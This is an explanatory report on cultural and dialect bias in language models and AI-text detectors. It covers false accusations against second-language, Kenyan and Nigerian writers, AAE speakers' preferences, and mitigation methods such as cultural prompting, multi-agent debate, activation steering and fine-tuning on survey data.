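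The manuscripts Park and colleagues studied do come from second-language authors, but the study has no native-speaker manuscripts for comparison. A detector that flags 100% of human texts is useless for everyone rather than biased against one group. The study also compared each manuscript with a version corrected by a professional editor. The detector MAGE flagged 16.7% of the originals and 7.6% of the edited versions, while Fast-DetectGPT flagged 25.2% of the originals and 31.6% of the edited versions. A second table in the paper gives somewhat different changes in the same directions. The effect of better English depends on the detector, so writers can't rely on it to avoid suspicion.

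In *Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection*, Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues (2025) ran 16 detectors on 41,743 essays by American school students, about a quarter of whom were still learning English. After adjusting for other factors, they found that ten detectors gave learners' essays significantly more machine-like scores than other students' essays, while two favoured learners. One of those factors was perplexity, which measures how unpredictable the wording is, so the adjustment may hide some of the bias caused by predictable wording.

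The unadjusted gaps were largest in inaccurate detectors. Stowe and colleagues measured accuracy as the probability that a detector scores an AI essay above a human one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The three detectors with the largest gaps had accuracies of 0.48, 0.67 and 0.26. The most accurate detector, Desklib, reached 0.99, and its average scores for learners and other students differed by only 0.001. Human judges' accuracy was close to chance, but they showed no significant bias against learners.

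Isley and colleagues tested GPTZero, a detector that universities can buy, and found no evidence that it falsely flagged international applicants, or those who had taken an English test, more often than others. The essays were 250 to 500 words long, and the study counted only GPTZero's highest-confidence verdicts, so shorter texts or a looser threshold could give a different result. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) also cites evidence that carefully developed detectors need not be biased against non-native writers.

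The evidence on dialect is less settled. Basu, Zhang and Raheja (2025), in *BAID*, tested four open-source detectors on texts such as tweets and text messages. They report that one detector, Desklib, recognised only 20% of AAE texts as human, 26% of Singlish texts and 35% of SAE texts. However, they say they used only human-written texts, and some of their other scores would then be impossible, so it is unclear what the percentages measure. Many of the texts are also too short for a detector to judge reliably.

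Even a low rate of false alarms adds up over many essays. If a student hands in 40 essays and each has a 0.5% chance of being falsely flagged, the chance of at least one false flag is about 18%, assuming the errors are independent. If the errors instead depend on a student's writing style, a few students will be falsely flagged repeatedly while most never are.

A low false-positive rate also does not protect people who use AI only to polish their English. GPTZero's "AI written" category includes human drafts that a model has rewritten. A student who works out an argument in imperfect English and has a chatbot rephrase it may therefore get the same verdict as one who had it write the whole essay. Jabarian and Imas point out that institutions may want to treat these cases differently, which a yes-or-no verdict does not allow.

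### Kenyan and Nigerian writers under suspicion

Many accusations of using AI come from people rather than detection software. In *I'm Kenyan. I Don't Write Like ChatGPT*, Marcus Olang' recalls spending days on a proposal and being asked to rewrite it with "a more human touch". Olang' traces this writing style to Kenya's primary-school leaving exam, for which teachers wanted a proverb at the start, an impressive vocabulary, linking phrases between paragraphs and a conclusion that returned to the opening. The schools had inherited this formal English from the British colonial administration. On this account, chatbots sound Kenyan because they learned from the same kind of formal prose.

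The essay is one person's testimony, but its explanation is plausible and doesn't require any Kenyan influence on the models. Chooi's comparison of Llama models suggests a more direct influence through Nigerian raters, but the evidence for it is much weaker. In either case, a reader who has learned to associate formal, balanced sentences with ChatGPT will tend to suspect people whose schools taught them to write that way. None of the detector tests described above tested Kenyan or Nigerian writers separately, so it is unclear whether software makes the same mistake.

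In July 2026, the Nigerian writer Jerry Falade lost a book deal worth a reported $2 million or more over suspicions that he had used AI. The crime novel by Falade, a chemistry doctoral student in Dallas, had set off a 14-way auction among publishers. allAfrica's *Romans sous soupçon d'IA* (2026) reports that his agent, Marc Gerald, withdrew the manuscript on 29 July. According to SmarterArticles' *Guilty Until Proven Human* (2026), the agency had checked with Falade about AI use while it was offering the book to publishers. The agency later said it could no longer substantiate what it had been told and indicated that parts of Falade's account had changed. Falade denies using AI and points to time-stamped drafts, notes and WhatsApp messages. Pan African Review's *AI learned from human writers. Now human writers are on trial* reports that he also blames racial bias.

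The published facts do not show how the novel was written, or whether the agency would have treated a white American author differently. Global Voices' *The serpent in the code* (2026) describes a similar dispute over Jamir Nazir of Trinidad, whose story won the Caribbean regional award of the 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize. In *Should We Care If African Writers Are Using AI?*, Aromolaran (2026) argues that the debate about AI in African literature rests on old assumptions about what makes such writing authentic.

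### Which variety users want from a model

Models usually answer AAE in SAE, but Basoah, Chechelnitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Not Like Us, Hunty*, found that AAE speakers did not welcome a model that used AAE. The researchers recruited 498 AAE speakers and 487 speakers of queer slang in the United States through the study website Prolific and paid them $15 an hour. Participants in the AAE group had identified themselves as Black on the site, and the researchers then checked that they used AAE.

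Each participant watched two short videos and answered hard questions about details, such as the colour of a watch. An assistant suggested answers in SAE for one video and in AAE or queer slang for the other. Participants could take the suggestion or work out the answer themselves, and the share of suggestions they took measured their reliance.

| Measure | AAE speakers | Queer slang speakers |
|---|---|---|
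| Reliance | SAE higher (0.12) | no significant difference |
| Trust | SAE higher (0.19) | no significant difference |
| Satisfaction | SAE higher (0.20) | no significant difference |
| Frustration | SAE lower (0.21) | SAE lower (0.25) |
| Sense of a social presence | no significant difference | slang higher (0.23) |
| Preferred assistant | SAE (0.44) | no significant difference |

The numbers in brackets are effect sizes, and most are small. The paper's abstract says both groups relied more on the SAE assistant, but the difference was not statistically significant for queer slang speakers (p = 0.09).

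The participants' comments suggest several reasons. Some AAE speakers enjoyed the AAE assistant, and one said its answers "felt more like me talking". Others found it unnatural or mocking, or objected to AI using AAE if its programmers weren't Black. Some thought SAE sounded more intelligent, which may reflect the low status of AAE as much as personal taste. In comments about the SAE assistant, participants most often said it was easy to understand.

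For the experiment, GPT-4 translated stock phrases from SAE into AAE, and the researchers kept ten that at least four out of five online raters recognised as AAE. A phrase can be recognisable because it is exaggerated. *GenAI*, an essay by writing scholars, includes ChatGPT's attempt at a recipe in Black English, titled "Granny's Soulful Mac and Cheese" and filled with spellings such as "ova" and "accordin'". Fleisig and colleagues also found that replies became more stereotyped when the model had to imitate a user's style. AAE speakers may therefore be rejecting poor imitations of AAE, and a test with suggestions written by AAE speakers could show whether they would still prefer SAE.

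The setting also matters. A participant in the queer slang group wrote that slang has "a time and a place", and answering factual questions may not be the place for AAE either. The participants did not write to the assistant in AAE, so the results don't show what people want when they choose the variety themselves. The safest reading is that a model should not switch to AAE based on a guess that a user is Black, but should be able to write it when a user asks, perhaps for dialogue in a story.

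The behaviour of multilingual writers offers some evidence of their preferences. Most of the program's international applicants used AI for at least one essay despite the ban, and the study did not depend on volunteers because it covered submitted applications. But an applicant may use AI for fear of being marked down for imperfect English, without liking the result. Second-language authors also paid for the human editing in Park and colleagues' collection, which shows that demand for polished English is older than chatbots. However, these authors were customers of an editing company, so they had already decided that they wanted polished English.

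People's stated preferences can differ from what they accept. Röttger and colleagues' British participants, also recruited through Prolific, liked the idea of AI making their writing clearer but generally disliked the idea of it changing what readers inferred about their background. They still preferred the AI version to their own in 63% of cases. Warning another group about such changes did not alter how often people edited or chose the AI text. The sample was not specifically multilingual, and people who do paid tasks online may be more comfortable with AI than others.

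### Using the standard and requiring it

Writers who use standard English to get a job or publish a paper have a strong case. They can't change a reader's prejudices before a deadline, and they suffer the consequences themselves if they refuse to conform. Standard English also reaches more readers, as Milroy acknowledges, and AI has made it much easier to produce, since writers used to need years of practice or money for an editor. Researchers who no longer lose weeks to English prose can spend them on research. Telling them to keep their writing nonstandard for the sake of diversity puts the burden of reform on the less advantaged side.

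The case against requiring the standard is that the people who require it don't have to learn how others use English. If every email from Mumbai is in American English, the recipients never have to learn that "kindly" is polite, and the next writer who uses it may seem even more out of place. Conforming may also help writers less as more people do it. Once everybody can produce polished prose, writers may face a different barrier that is no lower. An editor who wants to reject papers quickly may look at the author's university instead, and a reader who once objected to errors may object to text that seems too smooth.

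The two arguments are partly about different questions. One is about what a writer should do now, and the other is about what employers, schools and developers should demand. Someone can write a job application in SAE and still think it wrong to reject an applicant for using AAE. The Linguistic Society of America's 1997 resolution similarly combined the two views.

Developers have more trouble avoiding this conflict because they have to choose what a writing tool does when the user gives no instruction. Requiring a particular variety of English is easier to defend when another variety could cause a misunderstanding, as when a client in London might not know what "prepone" means, than when the reader understands the sentence and objects only to how it sounds. The arguments also depend on whether readers become more tolerant of other varieties as they see more of them in formal writing, which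 the experiments with writing tools did not test.

In the meantime, writers can decide which expressions to keep before they open the tool, then ask it to correct errors without changing those expressions. They should then compare the result with their draft. Participants in Röttger and colleagues' main study left 77% of the AI paragraphs unedited, even though they had been asked to make the text reflect their opinions. Finding out what the recipient allows also helps, since a rule that permits grammar correction may still forbid rewriting.

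Dated drafts, notes and a document's version history are better evidence of authorship than a detector's score, though Falade lost the book deal despite having them. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* recommends records of the writing process, such as keystroke logs, as additional evidence. Accused writers can ask which detector was used, at what threshold, and how often it flags human texts of the same length and kind. In 2023, having a chatbot make a human-written essay sound more native reduced false alarms, but this is now a risky defence because it can make an accusation of AI use true.

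## Methods that reduce the bias, and their costs

Users can try to correct a model's bias by changing the prompt, and a program can combine several answers into one. People with access to the model's weights can also alter its internal calculations or train it further. Prompts that ask the model to preserve a writer's voice, and limits on the model's word choice, protect parts of a text during editing. Other methods address the values a model expresses and the dialect it favours.

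### Naming a country in the prompt

Cultural prompting adds one sentence telling a model to answer as a person from a named country, and it works with any chatbot. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) reports that in Tao and colleagues' map study, this brought the later GPT models' answers closer to local survey answers for 71% to 81% of countries, but did not help for the other 19% to 29%.

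The wording of the prompt affects the result. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) tested three prompt wordings on 101 questions from the World Values Survey, in 13 countries. One stated the user's origin (for example, "I am from Jordan"), one told the model to answer as if it were from that country, and one asked how someone from that country would answer.

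The researchers compared each of the model's answers with those of the country's respondents. For questions with ordered options, the gap is the average distance between people's answers and the model's, divided by the length of the scale. The table shows how much each prompt reduced the gap compared with asking the question in English without naming a country.

| Model | Gap without a country | "I am from…" | "Answer as if…" | "How would someone answer?" |
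|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.34 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.37 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.32 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.31 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |

Asking for a prediction closed about a fifth of the gap for GPT-5.4 and Gemini, but only 6% for Claude. Stating the user's origin, which is how people are most likely to mention their country in a chat, generally did less. This smaller effect isn't necessarily a failure, because the prompt did not ask the model to adapt its answer. Translating the question without naming a country had little effect on Gemini, GPT-5.4 and Claude, but made Qwen's match worse.

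No prompt could have closed the gap completely, because each model gave a single answer while people's answers varied. If half of a population chose 1 on a ten-point scale and half chose 10, any answer would leave a gap of 0.5. The prompts may therefore have removed a larger share of the avoidable error than the table suggests. The instructions may also have weakened the prediction prompt, since they told the model to choose the option closest to its own view if it was unsure.

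The gains were largest for questions about religion and for countries such as Jordan, where people's answers differ most from the models' defaults. GPT-5.4's predictions improved the match by only 0.010 for Britain, where there was less to correct. Qwen's predictions for Britain, Canada and the United States were worse than its default answers. GPT-5.4 also predicted trust in institutions poorly, overestimating it in India and underestimating it in China.

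### Countries whose values change

A model can avoid the limits of a single answer by estimating what percentage of a population would choose each option. In *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026) asked four models for such estimates and used the results to place 40 countries on the Inglehart–Welzel map. When the prompt named no country, the models' answers were 0.49 to 0.62 units from a country's latest surveyed position. Naming the country reduced the distance by about two-thirds, to between 0.15 and 0.24 units. For comparison, the average country is 0.40 units from the centre of the map.

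Models can therefore describe many national averages fairly well when asked to. The researchers also named the year of a survey round in some prompts, to see whether the models capture how these averages have changed. Each country had taken part in at least three rounds between about 1999 and 2023.

| Model | Distance from latest survey | Average lag in years | Share of change captured | Reversals reproduced, out of six |
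|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.153 | 4.5 | 56% | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.177 | 7.0 | 45% | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.193 | 6.0 | 58% | 2 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.238 | 4.7 | 68% | 0 |

The share of change is calculated from the ten countries that moved clearly in one direction, including Germany, Brazil and Thailand. For these countries, all four models' estimates typically moved only about half to two-thirds as far as the survey results. Across all 36 countries with measurable movement, only Claude and GPT significantly underestimated it. The last column covers six countries that had partly turned back, such as India and Japan. A model's reversal counted only if it was sharp, came at the right survey round and covered at least half the real distance. Claude's estimates for Zimbabwe reversed at the right time but moved only 19% as far as the survey results.

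The lag is the weakest of these results. For each country, Daryani and colleagues found the survey round closest to the model's answer and counted the years from that round to the latest one. This count can't be negative, so random error can make a model look outdated but never ahead of the latest round. Claude's answer was closest to the latest round for 36% of countries, while picking rounds at random would give about 30%.

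A simple lag does not explain the direction of the errors either. Most of the countries had moved toward secular and self-expression values, so an outdated model should place them too low on both axes. Claude and GPT placed them slightly too low on the secular axis but too high on the self-expression axis.

### From a Western default to a national stereotype

An accurate national average can be a poor guide to one person's views. In the World Values Survey, 52% of Chinese respondents gave the lowest rating for the importance of God in their lives. A model that assumed this answer for every user from China would be wrong about nearly half of them. When asked to answer as a Russian, Durmus and colleagues' model exaggerated differences between countries even more.

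The risk is greatest for people who disagree with those around them. Jeripity Venkata's audit includes a newly married woman whose husband wants her to give up her career. If most people in her country would side with him, a model perfectly aligned with their views might advise her to give in. The individualist default could suit her better, although it would suit another user worse. Information about her country is more useful for predicting how her relatives will react than for deciding what she should want.

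A stereotype can also become outdated. Daryani and colleagues warn that a model that gives a country the same values for 1999 and 2023 makes a position held at one time look permanent. Users can reduce both risks by describing their own views and circumstances as well as their country. The model then has less to infer, but users have to write and disclose more.

### Debate among five cultural agents

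Some systems combine several perspectives instead of choosing one. In *Mitigating Cultural Bias in LLMs via Multi-Agent Cultural Debate* (Tan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a model answers everyday questions in five roles, called agents: an urban planner in Amsterdam, a computer science student from Guangzhou, a health worker in Nairobi, a caterer in Amman and an engineer in Chennai.

Each of the five agents first answers on its own. It then receives the other four answers and revises its own, looking for common ground while keeping some differences. A final call to the model summarises the revised answers. For a question about food, this process can add Jordanian mansaf and East African ugali where a direct answer mentions only roast chicken or hotpot.

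The researchers wrote 100 questions each in English and Chinese and had language models judge whether the answers leaned towards a culture. The table shows the percentage of GPT-4o's English answers that each judge labelled unbiased.

| Judge | Direct answer | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.0 | 93.9 |
| GPT-5 | 73.0 | 88.0 |
| Qwen-32B | 51.0 | 77.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41.0 | 54.0 |
| GLM4 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
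| Mistral | 17.0 | 17.0 |
| Llama 70B | 10.0 | 11.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 30.0 | 21.0 |
| Average | 47.6 | 57.6 |

The judge models' ratings vary so much that their average means little. After the debate, Llama rated 11% of the answers as unbiased, while GLM4 rated 99% of the same answers that way. Ratings improved clearly with four judges, barely improved with three and declined with DeepSeek-R1. The largest gain was in GPT-4o's ratings of its own writing.

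Tan and colleagues propose a vote among language models playing different cultural roles as a more reliable measure of bias. By this measure, the share of answers judged unbiased rose from 69% to 86% in English and from 77% to 83% in Chinese. The test used 100 questions and no repeated runs, so the Chinese gain could be due to chance. Ties also count as "no bias", and a majority vote can hide disagreement among the models without showing which of them is right. The study has no ratings by people from the five regions, which would provide an independent check.

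The method also takes eleven calls to the model instead of one, because five agents each answer twice and another call produces a summary. In a separate test with one judge, adding a third round of debate lowered the share of unbiased answers from 80% to 64%.

The roles may introduce stereotypes of their own. The instructions give the Dutch planner "rational analysis" as a value and the Chinese student "face-saving". The only African role is a woman in Nairobi, and there is no role from Latin America. Someone who wants to know what to cook may also find a balanced list of dishes less useful than a single suggestion. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that cultural neutrality is not the best goal for every task or user.

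### Adding a dialect direction to a model's activations

Activation steering changes a model's behaviour by adjusting its activations while it runs, without changing its weights. Activations are the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token and passes to the next layer. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, which introduced the REAL-AAE collection, used steering to make six models less likely to continue African American English text in Standard American English.

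The first step is to find a direction that represents the dialect. The researchers ran 7,000 pairs of AAE and SAE texts through each model and subtracted the SAE activations from the AAE activations, layer by layer. They averaged the differences and scaled the result to a length of one. Suppose a layer had only two numbers and two pairs gave the differences (2, 5) and (4, 3). Their average is (3, 4), which has a length of 5, so the direction is (0.6, 0.8). The subtraction should largely remove the effect of topic because the two texts in each pair have the same content.

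The second step finds the layers that most affect the model's choice between an AAE and an SAE ending. The researchers disturbed this choice by adding random noise to the numbers representing AAE features in the input, such as "ain't". They then restored the original activations in one layer at a time and measured how far this moved the model towards the AAE ending. They kept the four layers with the largest effects and weighted them by effect size.

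The last step adds the direction at these layers for every token:

new activation = old activation + β × w × direction.

Here w is the layer's weight and β is the overall strength, which the researchers set separately for each model. With β = 0.5 and w = 0.4, the layer in the example would add 0.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.12, 0.16).

The table compares steering with two alternatives on 2,000 new pairs. One puts four worked examples in the prompt. The other is fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The figures show how often a model chose the AAE ending after an AAE beginning.

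| Model | Unchanged | Examples in the prompt | LoRA fine-tuning | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 39.3% | 44.8% | 45.1% | 58.3% |
| Phi-3 Medium | 32.6% | 42.5% | 42.7% | 56.9% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 29.5% | 36.3% | 41.6% | 50.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 43.8% | 51.6% | 50.9% | 66.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 42.9% | 48.4% | 51.8% | 61.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 41.3% | 48.1% | 53.7% | 65.4% |

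Steering worked best for every model. It also raised the share of tweets that the models labelled the same way (positive, negative or neutral) in AAE and SAE by 4 to 14 percentage points. But the models still chose the SAE ending after an AAE beginning in a third to a half of cases, and the log-probability bias fell by only 7% to 21%.

The comparison between methods is more reliable than the absolute percentages. The unmodified Gemma chose the AAE ending 42.9% of the time in this test but 63.4% in the paper's earlier audit. The two tests used different tweets from the same collection, which would not normally produce a gap of 20 points. Choosing the layers carefully also matters less than the method's design suggests. In Phi-4, steering four random layers reduced log-probability bias about two-thirds as much as steering the selected layers.

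To test how the model writes, rather than how it chooses between ready-made endings, three AAE speakers compared steered and unsteered continuations of 200 AAE texts without knowing which was which. They found the steered version a better match for the dialect in 73.0% of judgments and the unsteered one in 9.8%. They flagged 5.1% of the steered continuations as exaggerated, compared with 35.2% of the unsteered ones. This is encouraging because exaggeration is a common complaint about models' AAE. But the three speakers belonged to the research team, so ratings by outsiders would be stronger evidence.

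At the chosen strengths, steering had little effect on scores in general knowledge and mathematics, but it made SAE text 19% less predictable to Phi-3, compared with less than 5% for the other models. Stronger steering does more harm. At full strength, Phi-4 chose the SAE ending after an SAE beginning only 68% of the time, down from 89%. The method also requires access to a model's activations, so users of a commercial chatbot can't apply it themselves. The same technique could suppress AAE if someone subtracted the direction instead of adding it.

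### Fine-tuning on survey answers

Fine-tuning can make a change permanent, so users don't have to prompt for it each time. Czolgowski and Iyasele tested whether a small amount of training could correct a model for the groups it represents worst. They described 63 groups by country (China, Slovakia or the United States), sex, age and education. They asked each model to rate how important God is in the lives of each group's members, on a scale from 1 to 10, and collected 100 answers per group.

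The measure of bias was the Wasserstein distance, which depends on how many answers would have to move, and how far, to turn the model's distribution into the human one. A distance of 0 means the distributions are identical, and 1 means all the human answers are at one end of the scale and all the model's answers are at the other. For American men aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education, the Polish model Bielik answered 5 about 90% of the time, while 37% of the real respondents answered 10. The distance for this group was 0.365.

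The five groups on which Bielik did worst were all American. The researchers trained it with LoRA on 1,180 examples, each giving one of these groups' most common answer to a question unrelated to religion, the topic of the test question. Training took less than 14 minutes on one graphics processor. The distance for the five groups fell by 16.8%, and Bielik's results improved for all five.

After training, the five groups Bielik matched worst were all older Chinese people. Some change in the ranking is expected when the old worst cases improve, but before training Bielik had matched Chinese respondents better than Slovaks or Americans. Czolgowski and Iyasele conclude from a breakdown by country that the training redistributed the bias instead of removing it. A developer who checked only the target groups would have missed this. The test used a single question, so it's unclear whether the same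 shift would occur for other values.

### Closer to the survey, but less diverse

Training on survey answers can also make a model treat different people as the same. Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, fine-tuned six models on answers from 20 respondents in each of 14 countries. They then had the models answer 31 questions as other respondents, described by characteristics such as country, sex, age and social class.

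The alignment score measures how similar a model's answer is to that of the real person. For ordered options,

similarity = 1 − |answer 1 − answer 2| / (number of options − 1),

so neighbouring answers on a four-point scale have a similarity of 0.67. For other questions, it is 1 if the answers match and 0 if they don't. The diversity score uses the same formula but compares the model's answers for people from different countries, and it rises as those answers become less similar. Both scores run from 0 to 100.

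Alignment rose in all six models, by between 1.7 and 11.9 points. The table shows the changes in diversity and in the average number of different options chosen per question.

| | Diversity before | Diversity after | Options used before | Options used after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 17.5 | 5.7 | 2.48 | 1.07 |
| Llama 3 8B | 21.6 | 10.0 | 2.06 | 1.51 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.5 | 3.9 | 2.31 | 1.65 |
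| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.2 | 5.1 | 2.66 | 1.06 |
| Qwen3 4B | 21.3 | 10.0 | 2.39 | 1.42 |
| Mistral 7B | 26.9 | 5.7 | 2.64 | 1.19 |
| Survey respondents | 37.9 | 37.9 | 3.61 | 3.61 |

After training, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 matched individual respondents better on average, but they gave the same answer for almost every respondent on most questions.

Some of this loss raises the alignment score. Suppose 60% of a group answer yes and 40% answer no, and their descriptions don't show who will give which answer. A model that answers yes 60% of the time will match respondents in 52% of cases (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), while one that always answers yes will match them in 60%. The first model would do better on the Wasserstein distance, which compares whole distributions instead of individual answers.

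The score does not explain all the flattening. A model that learned each country's most common answer would still distinguish between countries where that answer differs. The trained models also sometimes settled on an answer that was not the most common one. Asked how much they trust people of another nationality, 53.8% of respondents chose "somewhat", but nearly all the trained models always answered "not very much". Zhang and colleagues see this as a compromise close to most people's answers. By their formula, however, always answering "somewhat" would score about 79, while always answering "not very much" scores about 74.

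Averages can also hide a worsening match for some people. For one Nigerian respondent profile, training lowered alignment in every model family, with one Qwen model's score falling from 51.5 to 37.6. The experiment covers only small models and one kind of training, so methods based on preference ratings might behave differently. Developers can check for the problem by reporting the spread of answers and the results for each group alongside the average.

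### Models built for one region

A regional developer can choose the training text and the raters from the start instead of correcting a finished model. Bielik, for instance, comes from SpeakLeash, an open-source initiative in Poland. Czolgowski and Iyasele compared the original version of Bielik with Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3 on the question about God. Poland was not part of the survey's seventh wave, so they used Slovakia instead.

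| Respondents | Bielik 11B (Poland) | Gemma 3 12B (US) | Qwen3 4B (China) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slovakia | 0.249 | 0.306 | 0.286 |
| United States | 0.288 | 0.293 | 0.348 |
| China | 0.173 | 0.199 | 0.436 |

Bielik had the smallest distance for Slovakia, but also for China and the United States. This suggests that it adapted better to the described groups in general, not that it had learned Central European values. Qwen3 did worst on Chinese respondents because it gave fairly religious answers for a mostly secular population. A model's country of origin is therefore a poor predictor of whose answers it will match.

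Wedgwood and colleagues found a similar result with three other regional models. When predicting how people in three Arab countries would answer, the Arabic model Jais did 0.022 worse than its default answers, while GPT-5.4 did 0.114 better than its default. The Hindi model Airavata improved its match with Indian respondents by 0.031, compared with 0.093 for GPT-5.4. The Russian model YandexGPT slightly outperformed GPT-5.4 when told to answer as a Russian, but not when asked to predict how Russians would answer.

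These comparisons put regional models at a disadvantage, since Jais and YandexGPT have only eight billion parameters and their competitors are far larger. Comparing them with general models of the same size would show whether regional training helps. Predicting national survey answers is also only one possible use. A regional model may write more natural Arabic or Hindi, or let local institutions control its future training, and the survey tests measure neither.

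### Who chooses the target

All these methods require someone to decide what a better answer would be. In the studies of national values, the target is usually the distribution of survey answers. Wedgwood and colleagues state that a closer match to the survey does not make an answer morally correct or mean that the survey result is a social ideal. Surveys show what people think, but not whether they want a chatbot to repeat it. A majority's answers could also become the standard for a minority that has long argued against them.

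Dialect raises the same problem on a smaller scale. The steering study used tweets as its model of AAE, and the three speakers who judged it came from the West Coast and the Northeast or Mid-Atlantic. Speakers from the South might have chosen differently. The researchers recommend consulting the affected communities and considering users' consent. Since many AAE speakers in Basoah and colleagues' experiment preferred an assistant that used SAE, steering would work better as a setting that users switch on.

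User choice works less well for defaults, because many people never change them. Developers could have people from the affected groups help set these defaults, and publish whom they asked and what they decided. User choice does not work at all when the model is judging someone other than the user. A landlord who uses a model to rank applicants chooses the prompt and the settings, while an applicant who writes in AAE may not even know that a model is involved. The landlord should not choose the target here, and the applicant's dialect should not affect the ranking.
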